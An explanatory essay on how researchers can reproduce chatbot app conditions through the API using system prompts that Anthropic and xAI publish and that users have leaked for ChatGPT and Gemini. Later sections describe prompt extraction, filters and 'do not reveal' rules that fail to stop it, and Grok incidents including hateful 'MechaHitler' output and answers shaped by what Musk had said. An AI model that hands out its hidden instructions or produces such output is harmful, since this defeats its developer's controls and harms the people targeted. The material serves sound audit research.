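# Rebuilding consumer chatbot conditions from published and leaked system prompts

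## What a chatbot app puts around its model

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and computes how it is likely to continue. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are consumer apps that run on such models, and more than a billion people use such apps. Before the model runs, the company's software combines the user's message with instructions, descriptions of tools and often facts about the user. The software may also screen the model's answer before showing it.

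The same companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send text to a model and get its answer without the consumer app. Most research on language models uses the API, because a script can send thousands of questions and save every answer. It is not obvious, though, which system the results describe. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, distinguish the model (the trained weights) from two systems a company builds on it: a developer system, which other software reaches through the API, and a consumer system, the app. On this view, even the API is not the bare model, because the company can filter inputs and outputs there too.

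A researcher who wants API results that hold for the app can try to reproduce the app's conditions. The obvious thing to copy is the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the user's first message and are normally hidden from the user. Anthropic and xAI publish some of their system prompts, and users have gotten the apps to reveal others and posted them online. A replay sends one of these prompts through the API along with the test messages. How closely it reproduces the app depends on what else the app does to the user's messages and the model's replies.

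### Why API results may not describe the app

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted harmful content in 63 of 120 answers from GPT-5 and in 52 of 120 from the older GPT-4o. According to Futurism, OpenAI objected that the group had used the API rather than ChatGPT, which has more guardrails. Even if the counts are correct for the API, they may not describe ChatGPT, and collecting more API answers cannot settle whether they do.

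Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges of Auditing* that most evaluations of chatbots' health answers query the API, because copying answers out of an app by hand is slow and the models keep changing. They warn that outside audits may therefore measure the model that auditors can reach instead of the product that patients use. Most earlier tests of suicide-related questions did use the apps, according to Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. But results from an app may not hold for the model alone, since a safe answer may come from a moderation rule or a refusal template, and another company that builds a children's game on the API gets neither safeguard.

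Developers compare models on standard question sets called benchmarks, usually putting each question to a model that has no memory of anything before it. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste identical prompts into their own accounts and compared the answers with API runs. When asked to recommend companies, the API models named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in the users' sessions. Users' accounts differ from one another as well as from the API, so a single API figure may describe few of them. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, ran an audit with personalisation switched off and still found an app-API gap, a difference in measured behaviour between an app and the closest matching API model.

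Neumann and Singh argue in *Caught in the Cascade* that auditors tend to examine either the model or the finished application and miss the "middle layers" that transform text between them.

### How one message becomes a long text

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Each time, the software hands it one continuous text, the context, and the model continues that text. OpenAI documents the assembly for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, in a guide to a format called harmony. The guide does not cover ChatGPT itself, but OpenAI modelled the format on one of its commercial APIs, so the pieces are probably similar. In the guide's worked example a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the model receives, in this order:

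1. A system message. It gives the model's identity (ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI), the date at which its knowledge ends, the current date, the reasoning effort (high), and the channels in which the model may write, with separate ones for reasoning and for the final answer.
2. A developer message. It holds the instructions proper, here to use a friendly tone, and the tool definitions: the name, description and parameter schema that tell the model what each tool does and how to call it. The example defines three tools, one of which returns the current weather in a given place.
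3. The user's question.
4. A marker that opens the model's own turn.

After the user types one short question, the model continues from the marker. It writes a line of reasoning and a call to the weather tool with the location filled in, then stops. The software runs the tool, appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) and sends the entire text, including the reasoning, back to the model so it can answer.

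OpenAI notes that the developer message is what people normally mean by a system prompt. In an app, the conversation opens with a system message and a developer message, and the user writes neither. OpenAI trained the models to rank messages when instructions conflict: system first, then developer, user, the model's own output, and tool results last. A researcher who pastes a leaked system prompt into the user message therefore creates a different condition from one who puts the same words in the developer message.

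A consumer app's system prompt begins with a core prompt, the general section on behaviour. The app adds a feature block for each function that is on, such as search, memory or file creation. In memory injection, the app inserts stored facts about the user, or summaries of past chats, into a new conversation. ChatGPT keeps a memory bank of this sort, and Gemini can draw on a user's search history. The earlier turns of the conversation follow, though not necessarily in full. OpenAI advises developers to drop the model's reasoning from previous turns once it has given a final answer, but to keep it while a tool call is under way. The developer's software can also insert a reminder mid-conversation, long after the system prompt.

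### What a bare API call contains

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* shows the other extreme. Its simplest request names a model (Claude Opus 5.5), limits the answer to 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and contains one message, "Hello, Claude". The API reports 12 input tokens. Some of these are the greeting and the rest are presumably formatting, which leaves too few for a hidden system prompt of any length, unless Anthropic leaves such text out of the count.

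By default, the caller must resend the whole conversation with each new message. Adding the model's reply and a second question brings the example to 30 input tokens. The caller can also invent the earlier replies, which gives a researcher control over the history that an app's user lacks. An optional field holds a system prompt. On recent Claude models, the caller can also place a system message partway through the conversation, with the same authority as the system prompt. A researcher who knows the wording of a reminder that an app inserts can therefore put it where the app would.

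Many researchers leave the system field empty. Pu and colleagues did so for their API conditions, as did Cantor and colleagues wherever the service allowed it. This gives a clean baseline, but app users never encounter it. The baseline also does not reflect changes to the app over time. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the app's system prompt do not apply to the API.

### An answer as a draw from a distribution

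Put the same message twice to the same model and the answers will usually differ, because the software draws each token at random from the probabilities that the model computes. In symbols:

y ∼ p(y | m, c; θ, s), and then z = f(y)

Here m is the user's message, and c is all the text the software adds around it. θ is the checkpoint, one exact set of trained weights. s stands for the sampling settings, such as temperature, which favors the most likely tokens more strongly when it is lower, and top-p, which excludes the tail of improbable tokens. The model's output is y. The function f covers any processing after that, such as by a safety classifier, a separate model that screens messages or answers and can block them. The result, z, is what the user sees. Some classifiers can block m before the model runs, as Steel and colleagues report of Meta AI, in which case the model generates no y.

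An experimental condition is one setting of c, θ, s and f. Comparing two conditions means comparing two distributions, which takes repeated runs. Cantor and colleagues sent each of their 30 prompts 100 times to every app and every API. On a single prompt, 100 independent runs give a standard error of 5 percentage points for a behaviour that occurs half the time. Pu and colleagues ran each question three times, which would give a standard error of 29 points, so they draw their conclusions from averages over about 50 questions.

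A published prompt fixes only a small part of the formula. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current Claude model, and the app uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Replaying it fixes one part of c and matches the app only in those chats. Feature blocks, tool definitions, memory injections and inserted reminders remain unspecified unless the researcher finds or writes them too. The prompt also doesn't fix θ, s or f. The model name in the API may not point to the checkpoint in the app, and the researcher can choose a temperature but does not know the app's. The API also has its own checks (Anthropic's returns a policy category with some refusals), which may differ from the app's.

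Suppose a researcher measures some behaviour in a bare API call, in a replay and in the app. The difference between the bare call and the replay is the effect of the core prompt on the API's checkpoint. The difference between the replay and the app is the combined effect of all the other terms, which these three measurements cannot separate. Even if the replay and the app match, the other terms may still differ between them, because their effects can cancel out.

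In an app, the other terms can depend on m. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, announced that ChatGPT had begun to switch models message by message when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Software that decides which model handles a request, or how much reasoning to use, is called a router. Pu and colleagues found similar behavior in ChatGPT Health, a health mode inside the app. They selected it by hand for 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight concerned the health of someone other than the user.

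### Nine layers and who can reach them

In an appendix to their 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues divide the path from question to answer into nine layers and record which ones they controlled, varied or could not observe. Recast as a matter of what an outsider can see and set, their list looks like this:

| Layer | What happens there in the app | Can an outsider see it? | Can an outsider set it? |
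|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input handling | The app takes the typed text and may preprocess it | The typed text only | Yes, by sending identical plain text |
| 2. Account routing | Account, subscription tier, A/B test group and feature flags steer the request | The tier, not the test group | The tier only |
| 3. User context | The app adds custom instructions, memory and earlier turns | In part | Largely, through settings and fresh chats; fully in the API |
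| 4. Provider instructions | The app adds the hidden system prompt | In part, through publication and leaks | Not in the app; yes in the API |
| 5. Inference settings | The company's defaults for sampling and reasoning apply | No | Hardly in the app; in the API, where it exposes them |
| 6. Serving stack | Servers schedule, batch and cache requests | No | No |
| 7. Weights | A checkpoint runs behind the selected model name | The name only | The name only |
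| 8. Tools | The app may search the web or call other tools unprompted | Often | Some have a switch; fully in the API |
| 9. Output processing | The app formats the answer, adds citations and may filter it | The result only | No, though a researcher can strip the formatting |

Wang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that, because they held user context and tools identical, neither can have contributed to the gap they measured. They acknowledge elsewhere that a platform may still respond to session tokens or a browser's fingerprint after the user has turned personalisation off. Gemini's app also gave them no way to disable web search, so they used the prompt to tell the model not to search, an instruction it might not have followed.

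Outsiders cannot see some of these layers, which is a practical problem for anyone who tests through the app. In *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, a comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on 100 written cases, the investigators report that they could not access build numbers, routing configurations, checkpoint identifiers or the providers' system instructions. They also withdrew an earlier statement that the temperature had been 0 because they could not verify it. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, a test of five apps in May 2026, treats names such as Grok-4.3 only as on-screen labels and limits its comparisons to the answers it collected.

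Such a label can mislead most about the weights. Steel and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, then ran the same attacks on ChatGPT, which mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the stronger GPT-5.5. The app produced harmful content less often than the API, but they could not tell whether its safeguards or the change of model caused the difference.

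## The prompts that Anthropic and xAI publish

Anthropic has posted system prompts from its consumer apps on its documentation site, and xAI has posted prompts from its own apps on GitHub. Researchers who use these texts do not have to prove that they are genuine, but still have to find out which chats they cover and whether the companies still use them.

### Anthropic's release pages

Anthropic released a full system prompt once in March 2024, alongside Claude 3. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic has regularly posted the prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has committed to logging changes. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, regrets that Anthropic posts nothing comparable for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Claude Cowork, its desktop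 agent for office work.

At first Anthropic kept all the prompts on one page and marked changes from the previous version in bold. By 2 September 2026 it had replaced that page with an index and a separate page for each model, where the prompts appear under their dates. Adding ".md" to a page's address returns the text in Markdown, a plain format that is easy to process with scripts. In the old single-page file, Anthropic put backslashes before angle brackets and curly braces, so a researcher who pastes that file unedited sends the backslashes to the model.

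One model can have several prompts in succession. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists 25 prompt versions for 13 Claude models up to June 2026, including four for Sonnet 3.5 and three for Haiku 4.5. On 19 November 2025, for example, Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 a passage under which Claude need not apologize to people who insult it. Willison (2025) quotes the passage, which also appears in the prompt for Opus 4.5.

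Anthropic sometimes changes one model's prompt because of another model. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of one of the model pages, has entries for 30 October and 9 November 2026, with the prompt in English. In the later entry, Anthropic added a newer model, Fable 5.2, to the product list and removed research on language models from the areas in which Fable has extra safeguards. To identify the prompt used in a study of the app, readers therefore need the date of the test as well as the model's name.

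Many of the instructions concern behavior that researchers measure, and a bare API call includes none of them. In the Opus 5 entry of 9 November, Anthropic instructs Claude to keep its answers brief, which affects any measure of length or completeness. Claude should also end persuasive texts written on request with opposing views, which would matter in a test of political slant. It should refuse to work on malicious code, even for educational purposes. After a factual answer about suicide, it should note that the topic is sensitive and offer to help find support.

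Anthropic's published text has one placeholder, `{{currentDateTime}}`, where the app inserts the current date. Willison shows that it was near the top of the Claude 4 prompt in May 2025. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, it appears only once, a few lines from the end. Willison thinks the late position makes sense for caching, because a server can reuse its earlier work on a text only up to the first point where the text differs.

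A researcher has to fill in the date placeholder without knowing whether the app gives the date alone or with the time. Leaving it unfilled is worse, because the model then cannot work out how old its knowledge is. Anthropic asks Opus 5 to answer as a well-informed person in May 2026 would when talking to someone from the date in the placeholder.

### The notice about web search

Sometime after the move to separate pages, Anthropic added to the index the notice that limits the published core prompt to some chats with web search off. Anthropic does not publish the versions that other chats use, including those with search on. Before that, it had described a system prompt that its apps used at the start of every conversation, without mentioning multiple versions.

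The published text fits a chat without web search. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic writes that Claude has no access to documentation and tells it to suggest enabling web search when someone needs newer information, which would make no sense if search were already on.

For Fable 5, which Anthropic first released in June 2026, a leaked text gives some idea of the other version. In the published prompt, Anthropic has Claude refer users with API questions to the documentation site. In the leaked text, which circulated under the heading *Claude Fable 5's system prompt leaked*, Claude has to say that it needs to search, then look through the documentation and answer. If the leak is genuine, the app was probably using more than one version before Anthropic's notice appeared.

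The search setting can also change how Claude applies a published instruction. The Opus 5 prompt has a rule about doses of over-the-counter medicine for children. If search is available, Claude looks up the product's label and reports the dose for the child's age and weight. If it is not, Claude gives no number from memory and refers the parent to the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. A researcher who replays this prompt through the API without a search tool should see Claude withhold the dose, but that result would not show that the Claude app withholds doses from parents.

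The published text is one version of the Claude prompt, used only in chats with search off. Adding a search tool to a replay does not reproduce a search-on chat, because the core text also differs. An instruction missing from the published version may still appear in another. The versions could share most of their wording, and I would be surprised if the ban on malicious code applied only with search off, but this can't be confirmed from Anthropic's pages.

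Turning search off in the app does not fully solve the problem either. Anthropic's notice covers only "some" search-off chats and gives no indication of which ones or how common they are. It also covers only current models, so the status of the older entries is unclear. A careful description of such a condition would be "the published core prompt for Opus 5, in the version of 9 November 2026, for some chats without web search".

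### Willison's version history

Comparing two long prompts by eye is slow. In April 2026 Willison had Claude Code split Anthropic's archive into one file per model and build a history of those files in Git, a system programmers use to track changes to code. Each recorded change, or commit, carries the date of the corresponding Anthropic entry. Git can show which words Anthropic added or removed between any two versions.

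By September the collection had its own repository and a daily automated job that uses an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to summarize each change. Willison chose Luna partly because it is cheap, but mainly because the material in Claude's own system prompt might influence how Claude summarizes it.

Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, uses the history to compare the prompts of 5 February and 16 April 2026. Three of the changes could affect a study:

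- Anthropic now allows Claude to decline a yes-or-no answer on contested issues and public figures, and to give a nuanced answer instead. Tests of political opinion often demand exactly such one-word answers.
- Anthropic removed a statement that Donald Trump is the current president. Opus 4.6 needed it because of its earlier knowledge cutoff, while the reliable knowledge of Opus 4.7 runs to January 2026.
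- Anthropic removed an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused them. The instruction was back in the prompts for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

Users of the app got the new model and the new prompt together, so comparing the app before and after the change cannot separate their effects. The archive lets a researcher test each prompt with each model through the API, for as long as Anthropic offers both models.

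The published history doesn't show when text moves from the core prompt to another part of the model's context. In the prompt for Fable 5, Anthropic told Claude that it could end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. That passage is gone from the prompt for Fable 5.1, but when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending conversations, it described detailed rules in a feature block that follows the core prompt. The evidence is only the model's own account of its context, but it is a good reason not to assume that text deleted from the published prompt was also removed from the app.

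Willison's tool copies the dates that Anthropic puts on its entries. Those dates may not match when a given user's chats switched to the new text, which neither the archive nor the Git history records.

### xAI's repository

xAI started publishing after an embarrassment. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects, and told users that its creators had instructed it to accept the idea as real. xAI apologized, blamed an employee's unauthorized change to the system prompt, and rolled it back. The company had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored answers about Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. After the May incident xAI put its prompts on GitHub and promised to keep publishing them there, as a news article from that month, *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, reports.

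According to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), in November 2025 the repository held prompts for Grok 4 on grok.com and X, Grok 3, the "Grok Explain" feature on X, and the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. It also held prefix prompts that xAI injects ahead of requests to Grok models on its API. Grok may therefore receive some of xAI's instructions even when a caller leaves the system field empty, so such a request is not necessarily a baseline without a system prompt. A replay would add the app's prompt on top of any such instructions.

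The list does not include Grok's personas, such as the romantic companion Ani or the therapist. Their prompts became public when Grok's website exposed them, as 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes.

Unlike Anthropic, xAI publishes templates. The files use Jinja2, a language in which a program fills in variables and includes or omits passages depending on their values. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a post on a Chinese cloud company's developer site, reproduces the Grok 3 file in translation, with its variables intact. Two of them work as follows:

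1. The first condition tests a variable named disable_search. Unless it is true, the prompt includes a line telling Grok that it can search the web and posts on X.
2. The second tests enable_memory. If it is true, the prompt includes several lines telling Grok that it has access to earlier conversations, and how users can make it forget them.

These two switches alone produce four different prompts. A researcher has to choose a value for each and render the file with Jinja2 before sending the result to a model. By default, Jinja2 treats an unset variable as false in such a test, so setting neither produces a prompt that tells Grok it can search and leaves out memory. If the API call has no search tool, the statement about search is false.

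The repository does not record which values the app used for a particular user, but an extracted prompt can help show them. phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*, posted a text from Grok 3 that opens with the same points as the template, in the same order. It includes both the search line and the memory lines, which corresponds to search and memory being switched on. It was posted almost three weeks before xAI's release, so phrawzty cannot have copied it from the repository. The match supports the accuracy of both the leak and the template, at least for the opening passage.

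### The July 2025 incident

In early July 2025, after another update to its prompt, Grok 3 made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison's best guess on 10 July was that two instructions in the prompt were the cause. Grok was to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and its answers "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if the claims were well substantiated.

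By 12 July xAI had published its own explanation, in which it blamed different instructions. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text did not appear in the history of the published prompts.

If xAI's explanation is right, a researcher who replayed the published prompt during the incident would have left out the instructions that caused it. Harmless output would have suggested that the system prompt was not the cause, and the researcher would have attributed any harmful output to the wrong lines. The researcher could not have learned from the repository that text was missing. Outsiders learned of the gap because xAI itself quoted the missing instructions.

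xAI's explanation may not be the whole story. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, found it credulous to put the behavior down to a prompt update, since a small change of prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. Willison's post leaves room for both: even if the prompt set the behavior off, a model that it could affect so strongly must have had weak safeguards. A controlled replay with and without the blamed instructions could test this, but it would need the complete prompt and the checkpoint from that week.

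The repository worked better a few days later, when xAI fixed two problems with Grok 4 and researchers could compare the wording from before and after. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompts and had posted the edits on GitHub by 15 July. One new line required Grok to form its answers independently of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another, in a separate file of per-turn instructions, told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

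Willison attributed the gap in the record to manual updating and urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live. With manual updates, the published text is accurate only if an employee remembers to copy each change. xAI set up the repository in response to unauthorized changes, but an employee who makes such a change is unlikely to copy it there.

### Whether xAI still updates the repository

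The repository appears to be dormant. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed its last update as 18 November 2025, while three of the company's other repositories had been updated on 10 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute dates the last update to December 2025, a small difference. SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, also rates the maintainers as inactive on its *grok-prompts* page.

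By May 2026, half a year after the files last changed, the Grok app displayed the name Grok-4.3. xAI may still use the old text with newer models, but the repository contains no evidence that it does. The files are best treated as a historical record of Grok in 2025, with a known gap in July.

This explains why two observers appear to disagree. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat apps. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still credited xAI with releasing its prompts regularly. xAI's files are public, but it no longer releases prompts regularly, and Willison's description is more useful for a study of the current Grok app.

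### What the other companies disclose

OpenAI, Google and Meta publish no system prompts for their consumer apps. The Future of Life Institute found none in July 2025, November 2025 or its latest review, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The latest review also found none from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral. Downloadable weights do not reveal these prompts, because whoever runs an open model chooses its system prompt. In 2025, Meta and DeepSeek did not disclose the prompts they used in their own services.

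Several companies do publish other texts about how their models should behave:

| Company and app | System prompt of the chat app | Latest known update | Other official text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | One core version per current model, for some chats with search off | 9 November 2026 (Opus 5) | A constitution describing Claude's intended values |
| xAI, Grok | Templates for Grok 3, Grok 4 and features on X | 18 November 2025 | System prompts of its coding tool |
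| OpenAI, ChatGPT | None | None | The Model Spec; base instructions of its coding tool |
| Google, Gemini | None | None | No detailed specification |
| Meta, Meta AI | None | None | A commitment to publish a specification |

The Model Spec is a public rulebook of about 28,000 words that OpenAI uses in training its models. It describes the behavior OpenAI wants, and much of its effect is already in the weights of the API model, so it is no substitute for ChatGPT's system prompt. Pasting it into the system field would create a condition that no ChatGPT user encounters.

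The coding tools reverse the pattern of the chat apps. Anthropic publishes prompts for its chat app but not for Claude Code. OpenAI's instructions for its coding tool Codex are public, as Willison noted in April 2026, and in July xAI released the entire source code of its coding tool Grok Build, including the system prompts. A researcher should check which product a published prompt belongs to, since "the GPT-5.5 system prompt" could easily mean the instructions for Codex.

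European rules may bring more disclosure, though not necessarily to the public. A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agrees to include the system prompt in a report on its model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, xAI has signed the safety chapter, and Meta has declined. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so OpenAI and Google can meet this commitment without showing researchers their prompts.

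## Leaked prompts and tests of their accuracy

Anyone replaying the system prompt of ChatGPT or Gemini has to work from a leaked text. Many leaked texts exist, and many are probably close to the original. But a replay needs the exact words, and a leaked text can be genuine in substance even if one rule is missing, another is worded less strongly and the formatting is lost.

### How hidden prompts get out

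Most leaks come from extraction, in which a user gets the model to write out its hidden system prompt. The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, so it can copy the prompt much as it can quote a document the user has pasted in. Developers can train or instruct a model to refuse, and can filter out answers that overlap with the prompt, but these defenses can fail. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested a filter that blocked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. The largest of the three models they tested with it still revealed most of its prompts in altered form. Some companies make little effort to prevent extraction. Willison (2025) remarked in July 2025 that OpenAI mostly no longer seemed to prevent it.

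The model generates a leaked prompt one token at a time, like any other answer, so it can switch from copying to summarizing or inventing without any visible sign.

When someone finds a prompt in an app's code, the text they get is exact. Jane Manchun Wong found more than 1,200 lines of instructions for an unreleased in-car Gemini assistant in the Waymo app's code, according to The Decoder's *Waymo's leaked system prompt reveals a 1,200-line rulebook*. Waymo may change these instructions before launch. The big chat apps usually add their prompts on the company's servers, where users can't see them.

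Prompts also leak by accident. In *Accidentally Uncovering the Gemini Flash 3 System Prompt*, a blogger shows Gemini responding to a question about a differential equation with a raw search request, followed by a fragment of hidden instructions that starts mid-sentence.

Volunteers collect leaked prompts on GitHub. *System Prompts Leaks*, which describes itself as the most comprehensive collection, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, keeps archived versions, and separates prompts for the apps from prompts for the APIs. Context Awesome's *system_prompts_leaks* lists more recent additions to the same collection, including prompts for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, and reports that it has 70,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Anyone can contribute to the collection, so each prompt's accuracy depends on how carefully its contributor worked.

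### What the ChatGPT texts contain

The best-known ChatGPT leak is dated 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. The copy in Dejan's *GPT-5 System Prompt* opens with the model's identity, a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, the current date and a ban on reproducing song lyrics. It then describes ChatGPT's tone, which should be "insightful" and "encouraging", with gentle humor. TechBriefly's *gpt 5 system prompt leak reveals new rules* (2025) lists phrases ChatGPT must avoid, such as "would you like me to" and "shall I". If the text is genuine, a count of how often GPT-5 offers further help would differ between the app and a bare API call.

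Much of the text concerns tools. In a Hacker News discussion of the leak, which the site frontpage reproduces, programmers noticed how often OpenAI repeated itself. The rules for the memory tool say three times in a few lines not to use JSON, a format for structured data. One commenter also found an apparent mistake in the instructions for making documents, which list Japanese fonts under Korean.

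Later texts are longer. A copy of the GitHub collection holds *gpt 5.4 thinking*, a ChatGPT text dated 14 April 2026. It has 1,444 lines and takes up 96 kilobytes, or around 24,000 tokens at about four characters per token. A rule near the top requires ChatGPT to read a separate instruction file before working on a PDF, a document or a set of slides. If a researcher replays only this text through the API, the model is instructed to read files it doesn't have.

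Leaks also cover individual features. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT and said it ran on custom system instructions written with teachers and other education experts. Willison extracted a short text with instructions to find out what the student already knows, guide with questions and hints, and refuse to do the homework. This fits OpenAI's description of the feature, which mentions active participation and supportive feedback, but OpenAI did not publish the wording of the instructions.

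### What the Gemini texts contain

A longer Gemini text dates from May 2026, when mkaramuk (2026), in *Gemini System Prompt*, posted it on GitHub. Four groups of instructions make up most of it:

- **Tone.** Gemini should validate the user's emotions while gently correcting misconceptions, and mirror the user's tone and humor. This would matter in any test of whether the app flatters people.
- **Layout.** Gemini should use headings, lists and tables so that readers can scan an answer, but avoid heavy formatting when someone needs emotional support.
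- **Closing questions.** A question with a definite answer gets no follow-up question. A broad question or a request for advice gets exactly one.
- **Personal data.** Gemini may use what it knows about the user only where this improves the answer, and should not explain where the information came from. Phrases such as "Based on" are off limits.

The text also forbids Gemini to reveal any of this. That does not count against its authenticity, because such bans do little to prevent extraction. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models and found that adding a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the accuracy of extracted prompts by only 6% on average.

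Commenters under mkaramuk's post argued about whether the prompt was real. One called it a hallucination because it had no safety rules. Another replied that Gemini's safety checks sit outside the model, and guessed that the prompt belonged to a different Google tool. Neither offered evidence, and the missing safety rules prove little because an app can screen messages separately.

The accidental leak is better evidence. Its first visible words are the end of a sentence about when to avoid mathematical formatting, with 180°C and 10% as examples, and mkaramuk's text contains the same ending with the same examples. Immediately afterwards, the accidental leak lists facts about Gemini's capabilities, including that the model is Gemini 3 Flash and the user is on the free tier. mkaramuk's text goes on to the layout rules instead and doesn't include the capability block anywhere. Google may have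 changed the prompt, or may use different versions for different models and plans. The model may also have skipped a block when it wrote out the prompt for mkaramuk.

The accidental leak keeps the bold marks around the two examples, but mkaramuk's text, as GitHub displays it, is missing both the bold marks and the line breaks. One commenter tried to restore the line breaks by starting a new paragraph after every full stop, which split "e.g. passport, visa" in two. Another rebuilt the headings and lists by hand. Within a day, the page had three versions of the same leak, and a researcher who picked the most readable one would be replaying a commenter's guesses about the prompt's structure. Those guesses could affect the layout of the model's answers, which the prompt is partly meant to control.

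### Three texts from one account

A rare chance to compare several extractions comes from a GitHub user who posted three ChatGPT texts in June 2026. Zei33's *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt A* and *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt B* (2026) both contain the date 27 September 2025, and *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt C* (2026) contains 29 September. The opening lines are identical except for the date. The rest differs a good deal:

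| Part of the prompt | Text A, 27 September | Text B, 27 September | Text C, 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tool | Long, detailed rules | A condensed version | Long rules with small changes |
| Scheduled tasks | Rules, with a remark in place of the examples | Shorter rules and one example | Rules, examples and full tool definitions |
| File search | A remark that the rules "were already given" | A short summary | Two partial versions, with gaps |
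| Personality | Long, with one item twice | Long | Two short versions |
| User's own instructions | A heading only | A list | Two lists that differ |

In part of text A, ChatGPT is plainly describing the system prompt rather than copying it. OpenAI would have no reason to write, in the middle of a system prompt, that the full rules for file search were in the original message.

The condensed rules in text B read like a real prompt, which makes the changes harder to notice. Text A bars ChatGPT from storing criminal record details, with an exception for minor non-criminal legal matters, and allows some sensitive information that does not directly identify a personal attribute. Text B keeps the bans but drops both exceptions, so a model that followed it would be stricter about what it remembers.

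Text C has a different kind of error. In text A, ChatGPT must ask for clarification whenever it is unsure whether the user wants something saved, but in text C it must ask whenever "the user is unsure", which makes no sense. The instruction to save what the user asks ChatGPT to save also has "should" in text C where text A has "must". Elsewhere, text C introduces an example of a valid citation, but the example itself is missing, presumably because the special characters were lost between the app and the web page.

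Text C gives the rules for making charts twice, in different words, and does the same with the user's own instructions. Unless the app sent both wordings, at least one version of each must be a paraphrase, so text C can't be verbatim throughout.

I think the three texts differ because ChatGPT shortened one long prompt in different places each time. Texts A and B have the same date, and where they differ, one is usually a shorter version of the other. OpenAI may also have edited the prompt between 27 and 29 September, which could explain the change from "must" to "should". A researcher could assemble a fuller text by taking the longest version of every section, but the result may not match the prompt used in any real chat.

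Other differences between leaks are probably real, so two people can post different texts and both be right. All three of Zei33's texts describe a "nerdy, playful and wise" mentor, while the August text has the encouraging assistant, probably because of a personality setting on the account. The text also depends on the model. The opening line of Zei33's *ChatGPT 4o System Prompt* (2026), also dated 27 September, identifies the model as GPT-4o. A company may also be testing a new prompt on some of its users, who can't tell which group they are in.

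### Invented, retrieved and planted text

A model can also make up a prompt. In *System instruction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user posted long instructions from Gemini 2.0 and asked whether Gemini had made them up. The first part looks like genuine tool documentation, with Python code, and stops in the middle of a web address. In a later post, the same user added text from Gemini about how its tools work internally. The user presented this text alongside the rest, but it is speculation by the model. It describes what is "likely" and includes a statement that Gemini cannot see the limits it describes.

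If an app has web access, the model may look up a leaked prompt instead of reciting its own. This was one explanation for the odd behavior of Grok 4 Heavy, the version of Grok in xAI's $300-a-month plan. In July 2025 an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy would not show its system prompt, and that it answered yes when asked whether this was because of explicit instructions. Willison found this notable because an xAI engineer had written that the company deliberately did not protect its prompts.

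Willison then corrected the story twice. The refusal might have been a display bug, because xAI puts XML tags (labels in angle brackets) in its prompts and the website may have failed to show text that contained them. Another user had since obtained something that looked like a Grok prompt. But Grok 4 Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a web search, and xAI shows too little of how Heavy produces its answers to tell. The possible explanations are therefore a ban on disclosure, a display fault, and a text that belonged to a different product. Grok's "yes" does not help to choose between them, because a model may agree with a leading question whether or not its prompt bans disclosure.

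Web search is a growing problem for prompt extraction in general. As the GitHub collections become more popular, an app can more easily find an old leak and present it as its current prompt. The leaks may also be in later models' training data, in which case turning search off is not enough to prevent this.

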